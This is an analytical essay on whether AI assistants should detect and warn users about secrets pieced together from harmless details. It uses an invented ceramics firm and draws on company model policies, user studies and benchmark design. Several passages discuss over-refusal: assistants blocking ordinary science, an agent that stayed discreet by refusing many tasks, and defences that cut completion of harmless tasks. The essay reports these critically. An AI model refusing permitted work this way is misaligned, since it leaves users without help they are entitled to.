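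The public benefits from both secrecy and openness. People in every country are safer if an assistant doesn't supply the missing step in building a nuclear weapon, whichever government classified that step. They also benefit when engineers compare results and when reporters find out what officials have hidden. Gorman's map could have helped both attackers and the cables' owners. An assistant therefore can't conclude that secrecy is better for the public just because a government or company wants it.

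### The case for watching

Users can't protect a detail that they don't know is sensitive. A leak check that users have to run themselves would mostly help people who are already careful. Roos wouldn't run it, because she sees nothing to worry about. This is the best reason to have warnings on by default and let users switch them off.

The assistant may also know the field better than the person typing. The question about 400 kilograms of powder K could easily come from a purchasing clerk at Pellworth who has never studied ceramics. A good assistant might know what the powder does to the firing temperature, which would make it much closer than the clerk to the expert reader Quist told classifiers to imagine. The models that Qiao and colleagues tested usually worked out the sensitive conclusion without being asked. But an assistant that knows the field may still not know what is secret. It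 may recognise that firing at 840 °C would be remarkable without knowing that Pellworth told all its customers about it last week.

Supporters of watching can also rightly point out that a single warning adds only one sentence, while the leak could deprive Pellworth of years of advantage. But a researcher who gets ten warnings a day will stop reading them, including the one that matters. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, recognises a similar problem with agents: users who are asked to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything.

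A warning also comes only after the user has sent a message, so if that message contains the whole secret, the provider already has it. When the secret is spread over several messages, a warning can come before the last piece. Telling Roos in March that furnace temperatures can be revealing might not have meant much to her, but a warning when she pasted in the abstract could have kept the temperature out of the published version and made her reconsider where to ask for powder K. Warnings are therefore more useful against aggregation than against most other leaks, provided the assistant can see the earlier pieces.

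Honesty is another reason for an assistant to tell the user about a leak it has noticed. By default, OpenAI's rules treat it as a kind of lying if an assistant deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. If the assistant has noticed that Roos is about to publish the firing temperature, saying nothing would be hard to justify. It doesn't follow that the assistant should search every conversation for leaks, or that the provider should link her accounts to find more.

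### The case against watching

One worry is that assistants would get in the way of ordinary science. Technical work is full of numbers that could matter to somebody, and a model trained to treat them as sensitive might leave them out or refuse to help. Virologists and cryptographers would probably suffer most, since so much of their harmless work sounds dangerous. Supporters can reply that a warning leaves the scientist free to continue. This is a good defense of warnings but not of outright refusals, and it assumes that training a model to be more alert won't also make it less helpful. One agent in Goel and Gurevych's test was discreet partly because it refused so many tasks. Developers would have to check for this effect.

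Suspicion could also fall on researchers because of where they come from. In May 2015 the FBI arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a Chinese-born American physicist at Temple University, over emails to colleagues in China. Prosecutors said he had shared the design of a restricted device called a pocket heater. They dropped the charges that September, after experts explained that the emails were about a different device. The investigators had misread the technical details, and an assistant could make the same mistake far more often. If it also treated a Chinese name or a question in Persian as a warning sign, it would mostly suspect people who had done nothing wrong.

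The assistant should judge the details and ignore who the user seems to be. OpenAI tells its models to apply the same standards to everyone, whatever their demographic details, unless law or context requires otherwise. That exception could matter under export law, but an assistant should not guess anyone's citizenship from a name. Even a rule that ignores names could affect some groups more than others. Researchers who write in a second language probably ask for more help with unpublished abstracts, so they would get more warnings. This does little harm if only they see the warnings, but much more if a security office also receives them.

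It is also unclear whose secrets the assistant should protect. An engineer in Shenzhen may ask about Pellworth while Roos asks about a company in Shenzhen. If the assistant protects only the secrets of its provider's country, it becomes a tool of that country's government, and everyone else has a good reason not to use it. If it protects every government's secrets, it will help some of them hide crimes. OpenAI, for example, wants its models to give a plain account of the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square, although China censors the subject.

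An assistant can avoid most of this problem by not ranking countries. It can help each user protect their own details, whether they work in Shenzhen or at Pellworth, and refuse to share the small amount of weapons knowledge that would endanger people anywhere. This approach would leave most state secrets unprotected, including the navy's sonar at Harrow Point, and governments would dislike it. They can still impose legal duties on providers, as the Commerce Department tried to do in June. An identifiable official would then at least have made the decision, and a court could ask for the reasons.

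Journalists have a particularly strong objection, because their work often involves piecing together scattered information. Suppose a reporter compares Harrow Point's travel records with public hospital figures and discovers that the navy hid a radiation accident. A foreign spy would use the same method to find the new sonar, so a rule against combining such records would block both. Asking users whether they are journalists wouldn't help much, since a spy would also say yes.

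For whistleblowers, the answer depends on whom the assistant works for. Roos might want to send her letter about the fumes anonymously. If it mentions the furnace script, the date of a test and the powder order, Pellworth may realise that only she knew all three. A warning about that combination would protect her, and the assistant could help her remove whatever the regulator doesn't need. The assistant endangers whistleblowers if it watches on behalf of the employer or the state, or if its warnings reach anyone except the user. OpenAI tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, but the company monitors for policy violations and, after human review, may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

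Finally, watching may achieve very little. If the facts are public and other models will connect them, the analyst who wants to know Pellworth's plans can just switch to another assistant. This seems to me the strongest objection to withholding an answer.

The argument has less force when the harm would be catastrophic, because not everyone who wants to build a weapon is persistent or competent, and even a small obstacle may stop some of them. It also doesn't apply to what Roos types, because a rival can't learn from another model that Pellworth fires its coating at 840 °C unless somebody has revealed it.

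### What OpenAI's rules say

Several rules in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec bear on Roos's case. OpenAI has updated the document since then, most recently in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the main changes concerned teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance for older models and being clear about what a model can do. The notes mention no change to the rules on confidentiality or hazards, but they also mention small edits without describing them.

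An assistant that follows OpenAI's rules doesn't share private content from a user or developer without permission, and when in doubt it treats unlabelled content as confidential. It also avoids paraphrases "that could enable reconstruction" of that content. This is the closest OpenAI comes to a rule on aggregation, but it doesn't cover what users tell the assistant.

One of OpenAI's examples resembles the problem with Roos's abstract. A user asks the assistant to analyse customer feedback with an outside tool and post a summary on a public blog. The assistant is supposed to point out that the summary could expose individual customers and that the tool may store the data, then offer to show the user a draft before posting it. If an assistant did the same for Roos, she could notice the firing temperature before the conference printed it.

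However, OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users have the right to share text they paste in for editing or translation, partly because the model often can't tell whether they do. Under this rule, the assistant would edit Roos's abstract without asking whether Pellworth had approved it. That is sensible for most documents, but in an unknowing leak, the assistant would by default trust a user who has misjudged whether to share the text.

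OpenAI protects people more than companies. Its models must not give out private information about a person, even if it is available somewhere online. In one example, a user asks for the home addresses and other details of everyone who works at a company. The unacceptable answer builds profiles of the employees by collecting their names from social media, guessing their email addresses and searching property records for their homes. OpenAI has no similar rule for a company's plans, so the analyst's question about Pellworth would be fine.

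The rules on hazardous knowledge forbid detailed steps for making weapons. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the assistant should give neutral facts without the instructions, calculations or "strategic insights" that could increase the danger. It should generally assume good intentions and shouldn't question users about their purpose to decide whether to refuse. For example, it may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, but not for someone who says they want to build one. These rules cover individual answers and stated intentions, but not cases where several acceptable answers add up to an unacceptable one.

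OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two reasons for caution about asking more of the assistant. First, the assistant can rely only on what it sees in the current interaction, and it rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to the answer. Second, OpenAI doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, since that would make OpenAI the judge of moral questions for a very large number of people. The second reason counts against an assistant that weighs Pellworth's secrets against the public's right to know, but not against one that only tells Roos what she is revealing.

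### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the values Claude should have and how it should behave. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand the reasons for their rules so that they can apply broad principles in new situations. Under the constitution, Claude should volunteer information a user would want and be responsible with information people entrust to it. When an answer might do harm, Claude should consider how severe the harm would be, whether the information is freely available and whether the only person at risk has accepted that risk.

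Because Claude usually can't check who it is talking to, the constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might send the same message, then choosing the response that would work best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little harm with the answer.

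This method works well for the analyst's question, because the people who ask what Pellworth will launch next year include investors, job applicants, suppliers and reporters, and hardly any of them are planning a crime. It works badly for Roos's furnace script. Almost everyone who pastes in such a script has nothing to hide, so the best response to all of them is to fix the bug and say nothing. The method is designed for harm that the sender might do, but Roos is one of the people at risk. It would work better if Claude could see her whole history and apply the method to that, because very few people would send that script, that abstract and that question about powder K.

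The January constitution has no specific rule for an honest user whose individually harmless details add up to a secret. Claude could still infer from the broader principles that it should warn Roos, but users can't easily predict whether it will. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks technology companies' policies, quotes a separate Anthropic rule for users that forbids misusing "confidential or proprietary data" or seeking access to it without permission. That rule would cover someone trying to steal Pellworth's process, but it doesn't cover how Claude should help an employee who is giving it away by accident.

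In September, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide the development of its AI models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Both Revell and BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) present the code as an attempt to keep humans in control of AI. That aim doesn't settle which humans an assistant should side with when Roos, Pellworth and a government want different things.

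### When each side's argument is strongest

The case for watching is strongest when the user is at risk, the information is not yet public, and the loss would be severe or permanent. It is stronger still if the assistant can say what the details reveal, because the user can then correct any mistake. The case is weakest when the facts are public, the harm is modest or vague, and someone other than the user wants secrecy.

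| Case | Possible harm | Is it already public? | Who is at risk? | Stronger argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roos's abstract is about to include the firing temperature | Pellworth loses years of advantage | No | Roos and Pellworth | For watching |
| An analyst asks what Pellworth will launch | A rival learns Pellworth's plans | The pieces are | Pellworth | Against |
| Roos reports the fumes to a regulator | Pellworth retaliates, or workers stay ill if she is silent | No | Roos and the workers | For watching, but only on Roos's behalf |
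| Someone asks for the missing step in a nuclear weapon | Mass deaths | Perhaps in pieces | Everyone | For watching |
| A mathematician asks about a problem that protects widely used encryption | Criminals read private data | No | Everyone who uses it | Unclear |

The mathematician's case is difficult because the possible harm is severe but the user has no bad intentions. Refusing could delay honest research, including the search for weaknesses that Goldwasser wants to continue. Helping could produce a working attack before anyone has replaced the encryption. An assistant has more reason to watch for this the closer its answer comes to a usable attack and the more people still rely on the system.

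## What should the assistant do when it notices?

Suppose the assistant notices that Roos's abstract would reveal the firing temperature. It could correct the English and not mention the leak, refuse to edit the text, or do something in between. Refusing may not be the safest choice, because Roos would probably just paste the abstract into another assistant, and then two companies would have it.

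### From answering to refusing

The least intrusive response is to answer as asked. This is right for most technical requests, because most furnace scripts give nothing away, and it doesn't inconvenience the user. It is wrong when the user would have wanted to know that the request revealed something sensitive. If the assistant sometimes warns users, they may also wrongly take its silence to mean that a request is safe. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood et al., 2026) tested a browser tool that flags problems in chatbot conversations, and one user said it made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged".

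The assistant can also complete the task with fewer details. If Roos wants a more specific abstract, the assistant can describe how sharply the parts curve and leave out the furnace settings. This makes the abstract a little less informative, so the assistant should tell Roos what it left out. Vaguer wording isn't always safer, because "fired at low temperature" would give a rival most of what "fired at 840 °C" would. Some tasks, like the script, need the exact detail.

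Asking who will see the result makes sense when the answer would change what the assistant does. A summary for Roos's manager can include the firing temperature, while one for a powder supplier doesn't need it. The question takes a few seconds to answer, but it's irritating if the user has already explained who the summary is for. The user also may not know where a summary will end up, since people forward them.

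In a private warning, the assistant tells the user what the details might reveal and leaves the decision to them. This suits most unknowing leaks, because Roos can still change the abstract and may know something the assistant doesn't, such as that the lawyers have since approved the temperature. But the warning takes some of her attention, she may ignore it, and it can't take back what she has already typed. It also has to stay private, because a margin comment on a shared draft would show every co-author which number is sensitive.

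Sometimes the assistant should refer the user to an approved system or a responsible office, which at Pellworth might be a model on the company's own machines or the lawyers. Under American rules for nuclear secrets, in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), a trained classifier can review a document for internal use, but a document intended for the public generally has to go to the Energy Department's head of classification or an official with delegated authority. Review like this can take days, and a user with a deadline may skip it. A referral is useless to someone who works alone, and it would be bad advice for Roos's letter to the regulator about the fumes.

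A more restrictive response is to supply the facts without combining them. If Roos asks for one summary of the supplier, the process and the schedule, the assistant could write up the schedule and put the process in a separate document for the project team. The nuclear rules recommend a similar split, putting the secret part in an addendum so that the rest can circulate. Users then have to combine the facts themselves, which may be the help they came for. This approach fails with an outsider like the rival's analyst if the assistant hands over only the three documents that matter.

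Declining is right when the harm would be catastrophic and no milder response would prevent it, as with a request for the missing step in building a nuclear weapon. But the user loses the whole answer, including the harmless parts, and an honest user may never find out why. Declining rarely helps with an unknowing leak. Roos already has the information, and the provider also has it by the time the assistant declines.

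### What an agent can do before anything leaves

When Roos sends the firing temperature in a chat, it leaves her computer before the assistant can react. But an agent that searches the web or sends email for her writes the outgoing message itself, so it can reword the message first. Gurung and colleagues showed that a model can learn to do this for web searches. Rewording doesn't interrupt Roos, so an agent can do it far more often than it could reasonably warn her.

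A sensible starting point is to send only what the recipient needs. *AirGapAgent* (2024) gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant, which should pass on a name or phone number, and perhaps an allergy, but no other health information. When Roos's agent asks suppliers for 400 kilograms of powder K a month, it has to name the powder and the quantity but can leave out the temperature and what the powder is for.

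When the agent leaves out details, a search may return worse results, and Roos won't know why unless the agent keeps a list of what it left out. This approach also fails when the recipient asks for a missing detail. A supplier might reasonably reply that the right grade of powder depends on the firing temperature. The agent should then take that question to Roos instead of answering it from memory.

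If she has left the agent running overnight and can't answer, it can hold that one email until morning and carry on with the other suppliers. Pausing before every search would make the agent useless, but it should usually pause before it publishes something or emails a detail the recipient hasn't received before, because it can't undo either.

### Do warnings and suggested rewrites change what people share?

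General advice to be careful probably isn't enough. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cites user research in which even "privacy conscious" participants often revealed sensitive information indirectly.

The best evidence on suggested rewrites comes from Li, Xiao and Li's *Disclose with Care* (2026). They had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, and randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group submitted their transcripts unchanged, one could edit them freely first, and one could edit them with AI suggestions. The AI highlighted personal details and offered to replace each with a label or a vaguer phrase, such as "young adult" for "18 years old".

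The suggestions cut the number of personal details by 41.2 per cent. Among people who edited without help, the number rose by 2.6 per cent, partly because some expanded their answers. The quality of the answers didn't differ significantly between the groups. Both editing groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, so people evidently couldn't tell whether their own editing had worked.

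For Roos, this suggests that a reminder to "check for anything confidential" would achieve much less than highlighting a phrase and offering a replacement. But even with suggestions, participants left in more than half of the personal details, and those who had disclosed the most removed the smallest share. They also edited after the interview, when the chatbot had already received everything, so the study is better evidence about checking a text before publication than about stopping a leak to the provider.

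Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested a browser panel that warns users earlier, stopping messages that contain names, addresses or similar details before the chatbot receives them. Ten computer science students did office tasks such as summarising emails and searching contracts, first without the panel and a few days later with it. Eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy in the first session. When the panel flagged details in the second, three students replaced all of them, five replaced some, and two sent them unchanged. Because everyone used the panel second, practice may explain part of the change.

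The students mostly kept a detail if they thought the chatbot needed it. Some also worried about getting worse answers or having to put the real names back afterwards. The researchers had designed the panel to ignore certain details, such as financial ones. Four students noticed some of these or suspected they were there but did nothing about them, and only one student looked for more to remove. A filter that catches names but misses furnace temperatures might therefore lead Roos to think her script is safe.

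One student explained that the "combination of things" made personal data risky, so sharing a single item was fine. This reasoning is sensible for one message, but over several weeks it would lead someone to send the whole combination, one item at a time.

A third tool, *Rescriber* (2024), suggests edits before the user sends a prompt. In a test with 12 people, 84 per cent of attempts still produced a satisfactory answer, so removing details often does little harm to the answer. Participants removed about twice as many unnecessary details when GPT-4o made the suggestions as when a much smaller model did. However, GPT-4o has to receive the text to check it, while the small model can run on the user's own computer.

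The results for warnings without a suggested edit are weaker. Elangovan and colleagues recorded 45 people's chatbot conversations for a week, then had a tool show them warnings for another week. Afterwards, 44 of 45 agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But the share of flagged answers that users challenged or checked in their next message rose only from 8.7 to 10.8 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The tool flagged about 44 per cent of all answers, and most of its warnings concerned the chatbot's reliability. Users rated only 18 of its privacy warnings and found 8 helpful.

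The tool would also be a poor choice for Roos because, by default, it shares everything she wants to protect with a second company. It sends ChatGPT conversations to a Claude model for checking, and Claude conversations to an OpenAI model.

All four studies concern personal details or general chatbot risks, and none follows people for months. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a companion paper on the browser panel, notes that earlier research on such tools focused on short-term awareness. There is little evidence about research secrets beyond feedback on CSIRO's tool, which can replace a gene's name with a label such as "GENE_NAME". Scientists who tried it rated it highly, but the published summary doesn't report whether they disclosed less.

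### Generic labels

Some scientists already give their variables generic names by hand, including Sandra Laurentino, whose practice Zhang described. An assistant could offer to set this up for other researchers and suggest moving the numbers out as well.

Roos's script might contain a line that sets "coating_fire_temp" to 840. She could rename the variable "setpoint_1" and have the script read its value from a settings file that stays on her computer. The assistant can still find a missing bracket or a timer that never starts. Each variable needs a different label, though. In the panel study, the chatbot couldn't tell people apart when every name was replaced with the same fake one, and a script that calls every variable "x" would be worse.

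Renaming doesn't help if the bug is in the number itself. If the furnace shuts down because someone entered 840 in a field that expects Fahrenheit, the assistant needs to see the value and its unit. Comments and file names can also reveal the purpose after Roos has renamed everything else. Roos probably wouldn't think to rename things, so the assistant could suggest it once, the first time she shares a laboratory script.

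### A rule for when to interrupt

An assistant should interrupt when the harm it expects to prevent is greater than the cost of the interruption:

p × r × L × e > C

- p is the chance that the text reveals something that is both sensitive and still secret.
- r is the chance that a rival gets it if the assistant says nothing.
- L is the loss if that happens.
- e is the share of the risk that the interruption removes.
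- C is the cost of the interruption, including the attention it takes away from later warnings.

Suppose Pellworth would lose $5 million if a rival learned about the process, and a warning with a suggested rewording costs $5. Let e be 0.4, roughly the reduction Li and colleagues measured for personal details. The other numbers are invented.

| Request | p | r | Expected loss if the assistant says nothing | Harm a warning prevents |
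|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug the furnace script | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Improve the abstract, which the lawyers will check | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 | $4 |
| Combine supplier, process and schedule for a manager | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Improve the abstract, which is ready to submit | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 | $50,000 | $20,000 |

The assistant should fix the script without comment. A thousand warnings about scripts like this would cost $5,000 and prevent $200 of harm. A warning about the summary is clearly worthwhile, because a page that links a supplier, a process and a schedule probably describes somebody's plans, and it's much easier to steal and use than the same details scattered across three chats.

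Whether the assistant should warn Roos about the abstract depends largely on how close it is to publication. While the lawyers still have to check it, and assuming they would catch the temperature, the main danger is that someone steals the conversation. A warning then prevents $4 of expected harm and costs $5, which is close enough that either choice is reasonable. Once Roos says she is about to submit, a rival is 5,000 times as likely to read the same text, so the assistant should speak up even though, on these numbers, 49 of every 50 such warnings would be false alarms. Fifty warnings cost $250 in total and prevent an expected $1 million of harm.

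The rule can also help the assistant choose between responses. Suppose that declining to write the manager's summary would cost Roos $150 of her time and remove only a fifth of the risk, since she would write it herself and send it anyway. Declining would therefore prevent $500 of harm for a net gain of $350, compared with $995 for the warning. Asking who will read the summary costs even less, and is worth doing if she hasn't said. If the summary is going to a supplier with a 1 in 10 chance of passing it on, the expected loss rises from $2,500 to $250,000, and the assistant should suggest leaving the process out of it altogether.

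An assistant can't know these numbers precisely, but it doesn't need to for the script or the final abstract. Warning about the script would not be worthwhile even if the harm were 20 times larger, and warning about the final abstract would be worthwhile even if the harm were a thousand times smaller.

L is the easiest part of the rule to abuse. A model that assigns a speculative billion-dollar loss to every script will interrupt everyone, so it should count only losses it can describe, as the American classification order requires of officials. Someone also has to decide whose losses count. C also isn't constant, because it rises with every warning Roos gets in a day.

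### Warnings that give the secret away

Telling someone which detail is sensitive confirms that it matters. This does little harm if only Roos reads the warning, because she already knows that the process is secret. But a freelance editor working on the same abstract, or a thief who copies the conversation, might not know.

A warning confirms more when the assistant knows which details are secret. A public assistant has never seen Pellworth's list of secrets, so its warning is only an informed guess. If Pellworth has loaded that list into a company filter, a warning is close to official confirmation that a detail is secret. A visiting contractor could paste in the abstract with different temperatures and see which one triggers a warning.

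Governments have long dealt with this problem. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) told staff with access to secrets that they may usually read classified information they come across in a newspaper or on a website, but mustn't comment on it to outsiders. A comment is anything that would help an outsider find the information or learn that it is classified or accurate. For example, staff may collect public articles about nuclear weapons, but not only the ones that contain classified information, because the selection would show outsiders where the classified information is. The regulations in force in July 2026 still ban staff from confirming such information.

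The department also warns that replying "no comment" can reveal information. If an official denies three rumours about a weapon and declines to discuss the fourth, people will assume the fourth is true. The department suggests answering any question in a classified subject area with "We do not comment on this type of information", so that the reply is the same whether or not the questioner has guessed right.

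British public bodies can give a similar reply. They normally have to tell a requester whether they hold a piece of information, even if they won't release it. But the ICO, the regulator, explains in *When to Refuse to Confirm or Deny Holding Information* that in some cases they may "neither confirm nor deny" that they hold it. The Greater London Authority did this when someone asked whether the Mayor of London had an official car and what it cost, because either answer could have helped an attacker plan.

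Refusing to confirm or deny that it holds information only works if a public body gives the same reply when it doesn't hold any. Otherwise people will learn that a refusal means it does. The ICO therefore advises public bodies to decide in advance which types of information need this reply, and to use it consistently for those types. They shouldn't use it for everything, and they don't have to check whether they hold the information before replying.

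An assistant could give a general reminder for each kind of document. Whenever it edits a conference abstract, it might add: "Abstracts are public, so before you submit, you may want to check that your organisation has approved any process settings, quantities and supplier names." Because the reminder appears on every abstract, it doesn't reveal whether this one contains anything sensitive. The assistant also doesn't have to work out what the secret is, so it produces no analysis that someone could steal.

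However, a general reminder is least useful to users who don't realize they are disclosing something sensitive, and they need it most. Roos would read it, remember that the lawyers had approved the abstract, and submit it without noticing that the assistant had since added the temperature. Users would also learn to ignore a reminder that appears every time.

The assistant can help Roos more by listing its changes. From "I added the firing temperature from your script, which wasn't in the draft you pasted," she learns what she needs to know without any suggestion that the temperature is secret. If the assistant reports every detail it brings in from elsewhere, the list doesn't single out the sensitive ones. It can also offer a version with no process settings, which removes the harmless six-hour hold along with the 840 °C. When publication is close and only Roos can see the conversation, the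 assistant should add plainly that the temperature could help a competitor, because a small risk of confirming the secret to a thief is better than letting the conference print it.

Refusals are harder to disguise. If an assistant answers a mathematician's first twenty questions about an abstract problem and declines the twenty-first, it has shown where the weakness might be. A reply modelled on the Energy Department's, such as "I don't help with this type of problem", hides this only if the assistant also declines the other twenty. Refusing all such questions may be acceptable for nuclear weapons design, where few people need the answers, but in mathematics it would mean refusing a lot of harmless work to protect one result.

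## How should this judgement be tested?

The rule for interrupting depends on how likely a set of details is to reveal a secret, and so far that probability has been a guess. A developer could check an assistant's guesses against real secrets, but the people who hold those secrets usually can't share them, and the test itself would be a target for theft. An invented company such as Pellworth would work well as a test case and avoid both problems.

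### A company that doesn't exist

The tester first writes two short documents. One gives background on the field, for example that every manufacturer fires metal coatings at about 1,240 °C and tile glazes at about 840 °C. The other is a guide to what Pellworth considers sensitive, such as its ability to fire either product at an unusual temperature. The guide should describe what outsiders mustn't find out, because a limit on the number of details would bring back the missile-silo puzzle.

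The tester then writes sets of requests. In the simplest version, each set contains a furnace script and a conference abstract:

| Temperature in the script | Product in the abstract | Does the set reveal anything in the guide? |
|---|---|---|
| 840 °C | Metal coating | Yes |
| 1,240 °C | Metal coating | No |
| 840 °C | Tile glaze | No |
| 1,240 °C | Tile glaze | Yes |

Each detail appears once in a revealing set and once in a harmless one. An assistant that reacts only to 840 °C, or only to the word "coating", will be right half the time, which is no better than chance. To do better, it has to combine the two requests.

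*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) shows why the harmless sets matter. Its 119 scenarios include both sensitive and harmless combinations. In one defence, each agent tried to infer the questioner's intent. The agents blocked 89 to 97 per cent of the sensitive queries but completed only 53 to 62 per cent of the harmless tasks, compared with roughly 65 to 76 per cent under simpler instructions. In another defence, the agents pooled the questions they had received, and any one of them could veto an answer. They blocked 86 to 90 per cent of the sensitive queries and completed 66 to 70 per cent of the harmless tasks. A test with only sensitive queries would have favoured the first defence.

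It makes sense to run the Pellworth test both with and without the guide. An assistant that can read the guide is in the position of a company filter. Without it, the assistant is like a public chatbot on Roos's own account, and must infer from the background notes that an unusual process is probably worth protecting. In that case, the tester shouldn't penalise it for missing details it couldn't have known, such as that Pellworth hides one supplier's name because of an old quarrel.

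Some sets should also stretch over several conversations, with ordinary requests in between. This would probably fill a gap, because *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, found that the least-covered risks were leaks through combination and through inference across a session. It also found that each existing test covered only one of the places where an agent handles data. Short tests can also understate the risk. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents that kept information private in isolated prompts disclosed it much more often when they talked to other agents over time. After one disclosure in a discussion thread, another was about eight times as likely.

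### What to score

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Detection | The share of revealing sets in which the assistant notices the combination |
| False alarms | The share of harmless sets in which it reports one anyway |
| Timing | How many messages pass between the one that completes the combination and the first warning |
| Quality of the response | Whether the assistant identifies the right connection, offers a usable alternative and keeps the warning private |
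| Usefulness lost | How many fewer tasks it completes than the same assistant without the safeguard |

Scoring should take into account when the assistant warns the user. Suppose a set has five requests, the third completes the combination, and in the fifth Roos says she is about to submit the abstract. A warning at the third request is ideal, and one at the fifth still prevents publication. A warning at the first shouldn't earn extra credit. The matching harmless set can begin with the same request, so an assistant that warns that early will raise a false alarm there, which the test already penalises.

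To measure quality, the person who writes each set should list the acceptable responses in advance. When Roos asks for help with the abstract, these might include warning her, or leaving the temperature out and telling her so. The assistant would get credit for detection but score badly on quality if it refused to edit the abstract, or if it put a correct warning in a comment that every co-author can read.

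The tester can measure lost usefulness by checking whether the repaired script runs and whether the abstract still explains that the coating doesn't crack on curved parts.

A single overall score is tempting. Qiao and colleagues use one that combines the share of tasks completed, C, with the share of answers that leak, L:

H = 2 × C × (1 − L) / (C + (1 − L))

An assistant scores zero if it refuses everything or always leaks. One with 98.0 per cent completion and 88.6 per cent leakage scores 20.4 per cent. This is a good way to stop a model from winning by refusing. But every case in the test contains a secret, so the score can't measure whether a model also withholds details when there is nothing to protect. Publishing the five measures separately is safer, since a company with one valuable process and a university that publishes everything would weigh them differently.

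### Fields the model hasn't seen

If all the revealing sets were about furnaces, a model could pass by learning to treat furnaces as sensitive. The developers should therefore train and adjust it on some fields, such as ceramics and batteries, and test it on others, such as cheese-making and bridge inspection.

The hidden fields should include alarming subjects that involve no sensitive details. A hospital's delivery schedule for nuclear medicine might reveal nothing listed in its guide, while a cheese-maker's order for bacteria and a question about cellar humidity might together reveal a new product. A model that reacts to the word "nuclear" would flag the hospital's schedule and miss the cheese-maker's leak.

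The hidden sets should come from different invented companies, with guides by different writers, because keeping back a few documents from the same company isn't enough. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, note that earlier classifiers of government records performed differently when the records came from a different person or had a different reviewer. Even between two batches of papers from one White House official, the best share of protected sentences found ranged from 60 to 78 per cent.

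The tester can also keep the requests the same and change the guide. For example, the new guide might be for a company that announces its low-temperature process openly but keeps its powder supplier secret. If an assistant given this guide still warns about the temperature, it has learned a fixed idea of what sounds sensitive.

### What zero false alarms can hide

A good result on a small test can still be very weak evidence about false alarms. Anthropic's nuclear classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning test prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. The following calculation is inferred from those rounded figures and was not published by Anthropic.

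If c is the share of prompts that were concerning, and the classifier labelled every benign prompt correctly, then

0.948c + (1 − c) = 0.962

so c = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73 per cent. If there were 300 prompts, roughly the total that FedScoop reported, about 219 were concerning and only 81 were benign.

By the statistical "rule of three", if something hasn't happened in n independent tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The classifier wrongly flagged none of the 81 benign prompts, so its true error rate on such prompts could be as high as about 3/81, or 3.7 per cent. A classifier with that error rate would still get through 81 benign prompts without a mistake about one time in 20.

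If the classifier were run on a million conversations like those in the test, except that only one in 10,000 was concerning, it would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones but could flag up to 37,000 harmless ones. At worst, only about one in 390 flagged conversations would be concerning.

The true rate may be far lower, since 3.7 per cent is the highest rate that the test leaves plausible. At one false alarm per 10,000 benign conversations, there would be about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be right. But to show that the rate is that low, the developers would need to test about 30,000 benign prompts, as varied as real conversations, without a false alarm.

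A second stage of review changes the result a great deal. Suppose it clears 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 95 per cent of the true ones (both figures are invented):

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, at worst | 95 | 37,000 | 0.3% |
| After the second stage | 90 | 370 | 20% |

Staff could read 460 conversations, though the system would miss 10 of the 100 concerning ones instead of five. The second stage needs information that the first doesn't have. A similar model given the same text will probably repeat many of the same mistakes. Anthropic's second stage worked on the news conversations because it analysed many flagged exchanges together.

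When a warning is private, the user acts as the second stage. Roos can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, so more false alarms are acceptable from a leak detector than from a system that reports people to a security office. At the $5 per warning assumed earlier, 37,000 false alarms would cost $185,000. That would be worthwhile if each of the 95 true warnings prevented more than about $2,000 of harm.

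### What happens when people check the machine

A human reviewer in the second stage may trust the first stage too much. Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, tested this with 14 reviewers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Each read paragraphs about a weapon system, some with a label suggested by software. When the software wrongly suggested "unclassified" and listed the terms behind its suggestion, the reviewers' accuracy on classified paragraphs was 25 per cent lower than with no suggestion. Wrong suggestions without an explanation had no significant effect. Another experiment, with full-length documents, found no clear harm from wrong suggestions, but only seven people took part.

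Suggestions can still help overall. In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) had eight people review British government documents with simulated suggestions. Even a classifier that missed two of every five sensitive documents raised the reviewers' accuracy by 37.9 per cent and their speed by 72.2 per cent. These reviewers knew the subject but weren't professional classifiers, so they had more to gain than the staff at Sandia. A sensible compromise is to have reviewers judge a sample of cases before they see the machine's answer, which would show whether its suggestions help or mislead them.

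### Who supplies the right answers?

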